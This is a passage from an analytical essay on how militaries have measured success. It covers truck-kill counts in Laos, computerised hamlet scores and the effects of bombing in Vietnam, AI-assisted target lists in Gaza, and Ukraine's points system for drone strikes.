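For 1971, the Air Force reported nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and about 7,000 damaged, which works out to roughly 15,200 effective losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the agencies arbitrarily threw out 75% of the pilots' claims, but the formula behind this estimate kept 75% of the trucks reported destroyed.

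Even the discounted figures are hard to reconcile with the number of trucks North Vietnam had. The CIA put effective losses for 1965 to 1971 at about 47,600. It also estimated that North Vietnam had kept 10,000 to 12,000 trucks in the early years of the war, had imported 36,400 since 1965, and now had 18,000 to 23,000. Adding imports to the starting stock and subtracting the final stock gives total losses of 23,400 to 30,400, including trucks that wore out. On these numbers, the discounted claims were at least 50 percent too high. The CIA conceded that its import figures might be too low, but they would have to be at least 17,000 trucks too low to close the gap.

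In the Air Force's defence, the magazine cites the historian Eduard Mark, who found a rough match between the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported and the number that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought the claims were a reasonable basis for discussion. But if imports and losses had matched, the stock of trucks would have stayed level, and the CIA believed it had about doubled. In November 1967 the American ambassador to Laos forecast that, at the current rate of success, all the trucks on the trail would be gone by the end of the year. Pilots reported 531 destroyed that month, according to the CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967*.

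Even an accurate count would not have shown whether the campaign was working. Its purpose was to keep North Vietnam from launching a major offensive while American troops went home, and no such offensive came until March 1972. The delay is the best argument for the campaign, but other operations may have caused it. Nalty writes that the American invasion of Cambodia forced the enemy to postpone any large offensive planned for 1970. He concludes that the truck war did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

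An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic before the offensive. He conceded, however, that analysts could not tell from the size and frequency of the convoys that North Vietnam was about to switch from infiltration to a full-scale invasion.

### Scoring the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System came closer to measuring the political aim. From 1967, American advisers graded the security of each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. Under the revised system, advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. A mainframe combined the answers into a single grade.

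The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities based on evidence. It started by treating all five grades as equally likely, then revised their probabilities after each answer, using a table of how often that answer would occur for hamlets of each grade. In this invented example, the question is whether guerrillas entered the hamlet last month, and the answer is no.

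| | A (very secure) | B | C | D | E (very insecure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the answer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| How often such a hamlet answers "no" | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability after the answer | 36% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Points | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average number of points, weighted by the new probabilities, is 3.8, which the computer rounded to 4, or B. After processing all the questions in each group, it combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained.

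The calculations looked more exact than the data behind them. To fill in the probability tables, the designers sent questionnaires to officers in the field. The officers' answers varied widely, and the designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Still, Dell and Querubin find that large changes in the score accompanied real changes in security, so the score was a rough measure of security.

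Planners also used the score to help decide where to bomb. Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of these in advance, according to a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before they assigned an aircraft to a target. As the air war grew, the military shortened this procedure so that planners could assign more flights. They still considered a hamlet's score, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

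### Comparing nearly identical hamlets

It is hard to measure the effect of bombing by comparing bombed villages with others, because air forces bomb places where the insurgency is already strong or growing. If a bombed village has more guerrillas a year later, the cause may be the bombing or the growth that prompted it. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using the rounding of the computer scores.

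Two hamlets with nearly identical computer scores could receive different grades. For example, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 on two groups of questions would have them rounded to 5 and 4. The computer would then average these and round down, giving a grade of 4, or B. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.5 would have both rounded to 5, giving an A. The difference of 0.01 is far too small to reflect a meaningful difference in life in the two hamlets, but the planner saw a B and an A. If hamlets just below such a threshold were then bombed more, and afterwards had more guerrillas than hamlets just above it, the bombing is the likely cause.

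The planners never saw the unrounded scores, which the mainframe did not save. Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from probability tables they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. Their reconstruction reproduces all the original rounded scores. Their main analysis covers about 12,200 hamlets.

In the three months after a score came out, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average share was 28%. The two groups had not differed in bombing before the score. The most persuasive check comes from 1969, when the system was in a trial phase and the computer's scores were not passed on to planners. That year, hamlets just below a threshold were bombed no more afterwards than those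 just above it.

### What the bombing did

From then until the American withdrawal, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The hamlets just below also had more insurgents. For each extra percentage point of months with strikes, the chance that a village had an active guerrilla squad rose by about one percentage point. The average hamlet had strikes in 26% of months, so Dell and Querubin estimate that this much bombing, compared with none, raised the chance of a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. The table gives this result with several others, and its last column shows a 95% range calculated from their standard errors.

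| Outcome | Average | Estimated change, in points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| All posts on the village committee are filled | 84% | −21 | −40 to −1 |
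| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |

Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so insurgents moving in from elsewhere do not fully explain the increase. The strategic aim of the United States was a South Vietnamese state that could govern without it. The lower half of the table shows that where the United States bombed more, that state collected fewer taxes and ran fewer schools.

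Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. A planner who looked only at the latest score would have seen a dangerous place that needed more attention. Recorded Viet Cong deaths also rose near the more heavily bombed hamlets. Nobody can say how many of the dead were insurgents, but an officer who relied on the body count could have concluded that the bombing was succeeding while more villagers were joining the guerrillas.

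### The limits of the method

All of these ranges are wide. Two barely exclude zero, and the range for attacks includes it. The direction of the effects is much better established than their size. When Dell and Querubin fit curves to the data instead of straight lines, the estimates stay similar but become less precise, and some are no longer statistically significant. The headline figures are also extrapolations. The thresholds produced a 4.4-point gap in bombing, and the estimates multiply the effects of that gap by about six, which assumes that the effects grow in proportion to the bombing. That assumption may not hold, because the first raid on a village might do more or less political damage than the tenth.

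The results apply only to strikes that planners ordered partly because of a hamlet's grade, such as a B instead of an A. If planners had good intelligence about an enemy base, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, so such raids do not influence the estimates. Moreover, 81% of the hamlets were near the line between A and B or between B and C, and at the line between C and D the grade made no visible difference to the bombing. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the places where the Viet Cong were strongest.

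The method also fails if the grade affected hamlets other than through bombing. If commanders had sent fewer soldiers or less aid to hamlets with a lower grade, that could explain the guerrillas' presence. Dell and Querubin looked for such differences in ground operations, naval attacks, local defence forces and development teams, and found none in the following quarter. Their measure of bombing includes artillery fire, so the results are better read as the effect of heavy firepower than of aircraft alone.

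Most of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the scores, and a former adviser, David Donovan, wrote that his colleagues filled them in hastily and exaggerated progress. Haste would make the estimates less precise without creating a false effect, and exaggeration would create one only if advisers exaggerated differently in bombed hamlets, for example to justify the raids. But opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers also show worse security below the thresholds, and the effects look much the same in the year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese officials collected the data alone.

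Dell and Querubin found little sign that gains in neighbouring villages offset the losses in a bombed one, as might have happened if the bombing had frightened the neighbours into obedience. Where bombing had any effect on villages within ten kilometres, it tended to go in the same direction as in the bombed village.

The study also compares the US Army with the US Marine Corps. The Army relied on firepower and favoured the body count as a measure. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, put small units into villages and tracked their contribution to local security and development. Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the two services' areas, those on the Marine side had better schooling and health care, fewer attacks and less armed Viet Cong presence, though the Viet Cong's political branch was about as active on both sides. This fits the bombing results,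 but the services also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of what they counted from the effect of how they fought.

### Whether the counting mattered

Perhaps none of this affected the outcome. The South Vietnamese government was corrupt, and many of its citizens regarded it as the successor to French colonial rule. Kinnard doubted that such a government could win its soldiers' enthusiastic support. The American public turned against the war, and Congress restricted it. Even the truck hunt followed from a political decision. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*, the White House feared that raids on Hanoi and the port of Haiphong would widen the war, so pilots had to wait to attack supplies until they were moving in small loads along jungle roads. Jones reports that 68% of the generals in Kinnard's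 survey said the war's objectives had been "rather fuzzy" or less clear than they might have been.

The objection that the war was lost for political reasons is a good answer to anyone who thinks better statistics would have won it. It is close to decisive for Igloo White, since a perfectly accurate truck count would not have changed what the White House allowed pilots to bomb or how long Americans were willing to stay. It applies less well to the hamlet scores. The main political explanation of the defeat is the weakness of the South Vietnamese state, and the bombing made that state weaker where it fell, so the military method contributed to the political cause. Comparing hamlets with neighbouring scores cannot establish how much of the state's weakness across the whole country came from bombing.

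The vagueness of the objectives does not excuse the bombing, because the general aim of a government that could stand by itself was clear enough to judge a raid that closed a school. The computer was not obviously at fault, since it gave a rough but usable warning that a hamlet was in trouble. People decided to include bombs in the response, and they did not adequately check whether hamlets recovered afterwards, although the data were on the tapes. Simple comparisons that ignore the thresholds produce estimates similar to those of Dell and Querubin, but an analyst in 1970 could not have been sure that the bombing was the cause. Robert Komer, who had directed the agency that collected the scores, wrote in 1970 that making full use of them might have to be left to academics.

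## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

The American mainframe in Vietnam graded hamlets, but Israeli officers say software in Gaza has graded individual people and also proposed buildings to bomb. The war began on 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. Israel's declared aims were to destroy Hamas's capacity to fight and govern, to free the hostages and to end the threat from Gaza.

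Israeli commanders have described some of the software in interviews, lectures and statements. Most of the detail comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to two linked Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Seven were sources for +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) and six for its *‘Lavender’* (2024). Researchers have inferred much of the rest. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) give them access to the systems.

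### What the three systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF has confirmed this, and its spokesperson said in November 2023 that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Public reporting does not make its inputs clear, though experts suggest they include drone footage, intercepted communications and patterns of behaviour (Kreps, 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). Gospel predates the war, as it appears in press reports on the fighting of May 2021, which IDF representatives called the first AI war (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*).

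The officers said that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) infers how Lavender works from a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool for "finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

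The method is called positive-unlabelled learning. Someone training a spam filter normally supplies examples of both spam and ordinary mail. Israeli intelligence had a list of known militants but no list of known civilians, only a large unlabelled population. The program therefore looks for features that the known militants share and scores everyone else by how closely they share those features. People then choose the score above which someone counts as a suspect.

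The features Lavender uses are secret. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 gave examples of features that a machine of this kind could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender uses features like these, the war will have made them less informative. Within weeks, 1.7 million of Gaza's 2.3 million people had left their homes, and many had lost their phones or lent them to relatives.

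Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people already listed as targets and alerts an operator when one of these people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It also points out that phone location data cannot show that a particular person is in a particular building.

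The IDF disputes much of this account. In an April 2024 response to the *Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Days later, UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman had defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

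The denial is hard to reconcile with the officer's 2023 talk, in which he said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) offers a possible explanation. As Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise it, Lavender was meant as a store of intelligence in which analysts could look people up, but the IDF may have used it in practice to validate targets. The IDF would then be describing the software's intended purpose, while the officers were describing how they used it.

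### Where people approved

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone had to establish that the person was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find his address and learn when he was at home. The list held a few dozen names, so staff could do this by hand. After 7 October, according to the officers, the army decided to treat every member of the armed wing as a target regardless of rank, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

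About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's suspects by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the underlying intelligence. The one remaining check on junior suspects was to listen to a recording and confirm that the voice was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer identified as B. said he spent 20 seconds on each suspect and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still needed an estimate of civilian harm.

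The IDF says that intelligence researchers receive Gospel's recommendations and that operational and legal teams then examine them. A former officer agreed that a person looks at every target before an attack but said that this person need not spend long on each one.

The table sets the main figures beside the official position. All the unnamed officers spoke to +972 Magazine.

| Figure | Who gave it | IDF position |
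|---|---|---|
| 50 new targets a year before the software, 100 a day with it | Aviv Kochavi, former IDF chief of staff, on the record | Its own commander's claim |
| 37,000 people marked | Four unnamed officers | No such kill list exists |
| 10% of those marked in error | Unnamed officers, citing the hand-checked sample | An analyst verifies that each target is legitimate |
| 20 seconds to review a junior suspect | One unnamed officer | An analyst must examine each target independently |
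| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior operative | Two unnamed officers | Commanders weigh each strike individually, not by category |
| More than 100 allowed for some senior commanders | Two unnamed officers | No strike goes ahead if the expected harm is excessive |

The IDF mostly answers the officers' accounts by stating what its rules require. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target may have been breaking those rules or following a local interpretation of them, so the replies do not show that his account is false. It is also unclear from the officers' accounts how common such brief reviews were. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence.

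### How far the figures can be trusted

Kochavi's official comparison of 50 targets a year with 100 a day exaggerates the software's effect. He said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, not that this was normal. In the 2014 war, before the army set up its AI targeting centre, it struck at least 5,266 targets in 51 days. In December 2022 Kochavi made a much smaller claim, that the army now identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year. That is a twelvefold increase, compared with the 730-fold increase from 50 a year to 100 a day.

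A 10% error rate applied to 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, but the rate is imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would put the true rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%. A larger problem is that officers kept changing the threshold, and a sample drawn at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that when officers lowered the threshold the machine began "bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

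The 10% figure probably does not describe the list at its longest, when it included 37,000 people. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If that is right, at least 7,000 of the people on the list, or 19%, did not belong to Hamas. Some of them would have been members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimate of 30,000 may be wrong.

The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran a government as well as an army. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. A program trained on their phone records would tend to find similar people, and a checker using the same loose definition of affiliation would count them as correct. Listening for a man's voice would not have caught these mistakes, since most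 of them were presumably men.

B. himself defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". Testing his argument would require the error rate of the older manual method under the same pressure, which nobody has published. The manual method did limit the number of mistakes, because an officer could work through only so many cases in a day.

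Applying an allowance of 15 civilian deaths also requires a reliable estimate of how many people are in the building. Israeli officers showed journalists a live map of Gaza, divided into 620 blocks, that used mobile phone signals to show how many residents had left each one. They said it helped them decide where to act and which weapons to use. A block whose residents could not charge their phones would look emptier than it was. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be related data in the source code of an IDF website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The organization could not confirm how the IDF had used the data.

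### The output and the aims of the war

The IDF said that it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. By mid-December 2023 the total exceeded 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). These totals measure performance. Progress toward destroying Hamas's capacity to fight is better measured by how much of its force remained. Near the end of November, the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed militants, or 3% to 10% of the 30,000 members it thought Hamas had. The count missed some bodies under rubble or in tunnels. By then, Gaza's authorities had reported about 15,000 Palestinians killed, roughly two-thirds of them women and children. +972 Magazine found the authorities' figures close to Israeli estimates.

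The officers' accounts suggest one reason why so many strikes did little damage to Hamas at first. When a war starts, most of its senior figures go into tunnels, where phone tracking and house lists are of little use. Junior members were easier to find because they still went home. An officer who used Lavender called them "garbage targets", and another said that the army preferred to drop unguided bombs on them because precision weapons were scarce and expensive. The people the systems were good at finding were often not those who mattered most to Hamas's ability to fight.

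That criticism has a limit, because an army can't dismantle a force of 30,000 by killing a few dozen commanders, and junior fighters would meet Israeli soldiers in the streets once the ground invasion began. A strike on a junior fighter did serve the first aim to a small degree. Whether it served that aim on balance depends on how many others took up arms because of it, which nobody has measured in Gaza the way Dell and Querubin measured it in Vietnam.

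The IDF also struck what it calls "power targets", which are residential towers, banks, universities and government offices in the middle of cities. Officers who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, although each building also had some link to the group, such as a spokesman's office on one floor. This reasoning is a theory of change like those in the strait example, and Israel had already acted on it in 2021, when it struck nine towers. A security source who had followed Hamas said that "it didn't work", because the group did not care about the buildings. In the first five days of the new war, the IDF struck 1,329 power targets. The IDF says that it attacks only military targets and that Hamas uses civilians as shields.

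Bombing could also work against the aim of freeing the hostages, whom Hamas held among its fighters and partly underground. In +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, an intelligence source said of strikes on the tunnels that "mistakes definitely happened, and we bombed hostages". No public description of Gospel or Lavender mentions any adjustment for hostages possibly nearby, though planners may have made one elsewhere. Even with a perfect adjustment, the cabinet would still have had to decide how much risk to the hostages to accept in order to kill a commander, and ministers disagreed about this for much of the war.

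Most of the hostages who returned alive did so under truces and exchanges. The last living ones came home in October 2025, after the United States brokered a ceasefire. By then Hamas had lost most of its senior leaders and much of its arsenal, but it still had armed men on the streets in the part of Gaza that Israeli troops did not hold. The parties had left its disarmament to later talks, and Israel could not yet know whether the threat had ended.

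These results are weak evidence about the software, because ground troops, the blockade, diplomacy and fighting with Iran and Lebanon all affected them. The early weeks are more informative because the war was then mainly an air campaign and the officers' evidence is most detailed for that period.

### Whether targets or permissions set the pace

One explanation for the intensity of the bombing in those weeks is that the supply of targets drove it. Officers who served in earlier wars said that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had no targets of military value left after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. On this view, software removed that limit, and the bombing expanded to use the additional targets. The scholars Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris, wrote that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome" of such systems.

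The rival explanation is that political leaders and commanders decided on a far more destructive war, loosened the rules to allow it and used software to carry it out. The IDF's totals, collected by +972 Magazine, allow a partial test of this explanation. The daily averages in the last column are calculated from the other two.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09, 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
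| 2012, 8 days | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014, 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021, 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 5 days | 2,687 | 537 |
| 2023, next 30 days | about 12,300 | 410 |

In 2021 the army had Gospel and an early version of the people-rating tool, but it struck fewer targets a day than in 2008 or 2012. The daily number jumped at the start of the war in October 2023, when the army used much the same software under a different policy. Lavender cannot explain the first five days, which were the most intense, because the army did not approve its list for automatic use until about two weeks into the war.

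Half of the targets in those five days were power targets, which were never scarce. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted a reason to destroy a tower could find one. Policy had limited when such strikes were permitted, and senior officers said openly that it had changed. The IDF's spokesman said on 9 October that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy", and the air force's chief of staff confirmed that the air force had stopped warning residents with a small first strike on the roof wherever an enemy was present.

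Raising the number of civilian deaths permitted per strike can increase the number of available targets without any new intelligence. Each target file contains an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill, and a general order sets the limit. An order known as "Collateral Damage 5", for example, clears every file with an estimate of five or fewer. Suppose a headquarters holds 1,000 files, of which 100 have an estimate of zero, 300 have one to five and 600 have six to twenty. It can strike 100 targets at a limit of zero, 400 at five and all 1,000 at twenty.

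The supply explanation could still be consistent with the table, because the army had been adding to its files for more than two years since 2021 and may have entered the war with a much larger stock of targets. In October 2023 an Israeli colonel told the *Jerusalem Post* that AI had for the first time let the army assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. But if he was right, supply was no longer the limit, and something else, such as permissions, aircraft or bombs, determined how many targets the air force struck each day.

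The software made it feasible to strike the homes of junior militants on a large scale. Unit 8200's head of data science said in 2023 that a tool for locating dangerous people had cut a process of hundreds of hours to seconds. At even 100 hours a person, doing this work by hand for 37,000 people would take 3.7 million hours, or about 20 months for 500 analysts working twelve hours a day. Without the software, an order to target every member of Hamas's armed wing would have been largely impossible to carry out. Commanders could still have bombed whole districts, as they partly did, but they could not have bombed thousands of named men in their homes within weeks.

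B.'s account shows how the two causes worked together. His superiors shouted for more targets, and on days when too few people scored above the threshold, his unit lowered it. Another officer, from the targeting centre, said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The pressure came from people, as it had on brigade commanders in Vietnam. But in earlier wars, a staff under such pressure would eventually have had to report that it had nothing left worth striking, and its superiors would then have had to decide what the next week of bombing was meant to achieve. Because almost everyone in Gaza had a score, the staff could keep meeting the demand by lowering the threshold.

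The evidence suggests that command policy determined the pace of strikes at the start, and that the software later let the army apply one part of that policy to far more people than its analysts could have identified. The IDF could test this with records it presumably has of the number of unused target files each day, Lavender's daily threshold, and the date of each change to the civilian-harm limits. If strikes increased when the limits were raised, while thousands of older files were still unused, the higher limits were driving the increase. If the files ran out and the number of strikes then rose and fell with the number of new names each morning, the pace depended on the supply of targets.

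## Points for drone strikes in Ukraine

Ukraine's government scores its drone units through the Army of Drones bonus programme, also called ePoints. A unit earns points for every hit it can prove on video and spends them on equipment. Israeli officers said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, whereas Ukraine gives each kind of target its own value and changes the values as the war changes. The programme sets incentives but does not automate decisions, since pilots and commanders choose what to attack and analysts in Kyiv watch the videos and award the points. It is a clear case of a government expressing its priorities as numbers, and it shows how scoring can influence which targets people choose without software that picks them.

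### From strike to purchase

The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes an April 2026 strike by the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard unit. A drone flew at a Russian soldier in a field, and its video cut out as it reached him. A second drone then filmed his motionless body. The brigade needed both recordings because each claim requires at least two supporting videos.

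Units upload their videos to DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information. Barker (2025) reports in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* that analysts check the time stamps and the evidence of destruction. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, the analysts sort claims into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points.

At first, units converted their points into cash. Since August 2025, they have been able to spend points directly on Brave1 Market, an online shop run by a government technology agency. According to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, units choose from more than 800 products and order from the manufacturer, and the state pays. Delivery takes about ten days on average.

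Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's unmanned forces, said in June 2025 that units could buy a basic exploding drone for 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera for 4.5, and a heavy "vampire" drone for 43. His former brigade, the Birds of the Magyar, had earned more than 25,000 points in May and traded them for 600 vampires.

### What each target is worth

The point values are officially secret, but officials and soldiers have disclosed many of them. The table combines figures from the BBC, Barker, and Cleave (2026), who reported for the *Telegraph*. A dash means that month's report gives no figure.

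| Target | July 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Soldier wounded | – | 8 | 8 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | ten times a kill | 120 | 120 |
| Drone operator killed | – | 25 | 25 |
| Drone operator wounded | – | 15 | – |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 20 | – |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | up to 70 | 50 |

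When the programme began as a trial in August 2024, killing a soldier earned 2 points. The value rose to 6 that October and later to 12. Barker dates the second rise to May 2025, but the BBC still reported 6 points in July, and the government's own account, Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, dates the rise to September. Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending soldiers forward alone or in groups of two or three, so individual soldiers had become the main threat. The points for a tank did not change, but a tank was worth nearly seven soldiers in July 2025 and just over three in October.

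In September 2025 the government also extended the programme to supply runs by ground robots, and in December to evacuation by robot. In March 2026 it added snipers, army aviation and the mobile crews that shoot down drones, and introduced a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports a plan to vary points with the range of the strike, to encourage attacks on Russian supply lines and drone crews.

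In April 2026 the ministry announced that eliminating a drone operator would earn twice as many points as eliminating an infantryman. The published values were already 25 points for an operator and 12 for an infantryman, slightly more than double. Either the announcement changed little or one of the values had since changed without public notice. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*, the same update removed the limit on how far from the front a unit could earn points for finding a drone crew.

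Since the latest change, on 4 December 2026, short-range air defence units have earned five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for shooting down an ordinary piston-engined Shahed (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

### How a new value redirects a unit

A drone crew might spend its shift watching either a road or a line of trees. On the road it has a 50% chance of destroying one tank, and along the trees it will kill four soldiers on average. These rates are invented, but the point values are real, apart from the assumption that a tank was already worth 40 points in 2024.

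| Points per soldier killed | Road | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (August 2024) | 20 | 8 |
| 6 (October 2024) | 20 | 24 |
| 12 (2025) | 20 | 48 |

A crew that wants points will move from the road to the trees without an order when the value of a soldier rises from 2 to 6 points. At 12 points per soldier, it will stay there even if it expects to kill only two soldiers per shift.

The reward for prisoners conveys a more political judgement to crews, which is that Ukraine wants captured Russians to exchange for its own people. A crew that is certain of killing a soldier would earn 12 points, so on average it gains by trying to make him surrender if the chance of success is above 10%, even if he escapes whenever the attempt fails. The pilot does not need to know how the exchange talks are going. The cabinet agrees the values, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack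 system goes ‘viral’* (2025). In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, it states the payoffs in advance, a guide that the air commander in the strait example did not have.

But a fixed value cannot reflect the circumstances of each strike. A crew earns the same 12 points for a soldier about to overrun a Ukrainian trench as for one walking away from it. The new reward for jet drones could also mislead a crew. Suppose a crew has one interceptor left, with a 90% chance of hitting a Shahed and a 25% chance of hitting a jet drone. Aiming at the jet drone would earn an average of 1.25 times the ordinary award, compared with 0.9 times for the Shahed, but the crew would be far less likely to stop a drone. That choice helps Ukraine only if a jet drone does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a Shahed, or if the practice at intercepting jet drones is worth the additional drones that get through.

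Commanders say they ignore the points in such cases. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told the Guardian that orders sometimes require his crews to attack low-scoring targets to support an immediate goal. Another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, said that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Commanders have an obvious reason to tell a journalist this, but ignoring the points in these cases is also how mission command should work, since the local commander knows things that the cabinet could not include in a points table.

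### Supplies and data

Units had ordered $1 billion of equipment through Brave1 Market by the end of its first year, in August 2026, and the ministry said that more than 400 units had received deliveries. Laichter describes the intended advantage as a division of labour in which the government decides which threats deserve effort and each unit picks the equipment that suits its crews and its part of the front. The ordinary supply system continues alongside the market.

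Units earn very uneven shares of the points. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*, reports that units earned 914,101 points in one month of May, presumably that of 2026. The leading unit, a special operations centre of Ukraine's security service, earned 101,074. The Birds of the Magyar earned 66,718, so these two units earned 18% of the total. If about 400 units shared the points, the average was roughly 2,300, and the leader earned about 44 times that.

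The programme concentrates drones in high-scoring units partly by design, because crews that hit more targets make better use of them. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped to devise the programme as digital minister and is now defence minister, told the Guardian that it was becoming "a self-reinforcing cycle". But a unit may also score badly because its sector is quiet or because it started with too few drones, and the rewards will then widen a gap unrelated to skill. Brave1's director says that officials study the best units for methods to copy and identify weak ones for improvement. This could improve poor technique, but it would not help a unit that scores badly because its sector is quiet.

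The videos also give planners information they previously lacked. Fedorov says they show which targets units hit, how far from the front, and with which drones. The ministry uses the results, along with other data, to decide what to buy centrally. Soldiers have a reason to report promptly because they earn no points for hits they do not upload. Planners will therefore learn less about work that earns no points, unless units record it for some other reason.

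### Complaints from the front

The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and received mixed answers. Some soldiers said the programme replaced drones they had used up and gave tired men some motivation. One soldier, who called himself Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and attacked vehicles that others had already disabled. A drone commander with the call sign Stun told Barker that crews had argued in chat groups over who hit a vehicle first.

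A second attack on a disabled vehicle is not always wasted, because the Russians may be able to tow it away and repair it. The points system makes it hard to tell whether a crew attacked to prevent a repair or to earn points. Dymytro's complaint shows that the practice occurs, but neither he nor the BBC gives a figure for how often.

The problem is more serious when soldiers are wounded. In October 2025, killing a soldier earned 4 points more than wounding one, while a basic drone had cost 1.3 points in June. At those rates, a unit would earn more points than it spent by sending another drone to kill a soldier it had already wounded. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking a soldier whose wounds have put him out of the fight, so the scoring system could reward a crime. Brave1's director now gives a single value of 12 points for "a casualty", which may mean that the government has removed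 the extra reward for killing.

Some useful strikes earn no points. A pilot with the call sign Red told Barker that another team reached a Russian armoured vehicle before his did, so his team burned the log raft the vehicle was towing, which the Russians would have used to cross a river. "But unfortunately, no points for rafts," he said. Because the team burned the raft anyway, the anecdote is evidence of a gap in the points list more than of crews neglecting targets that earn no points.

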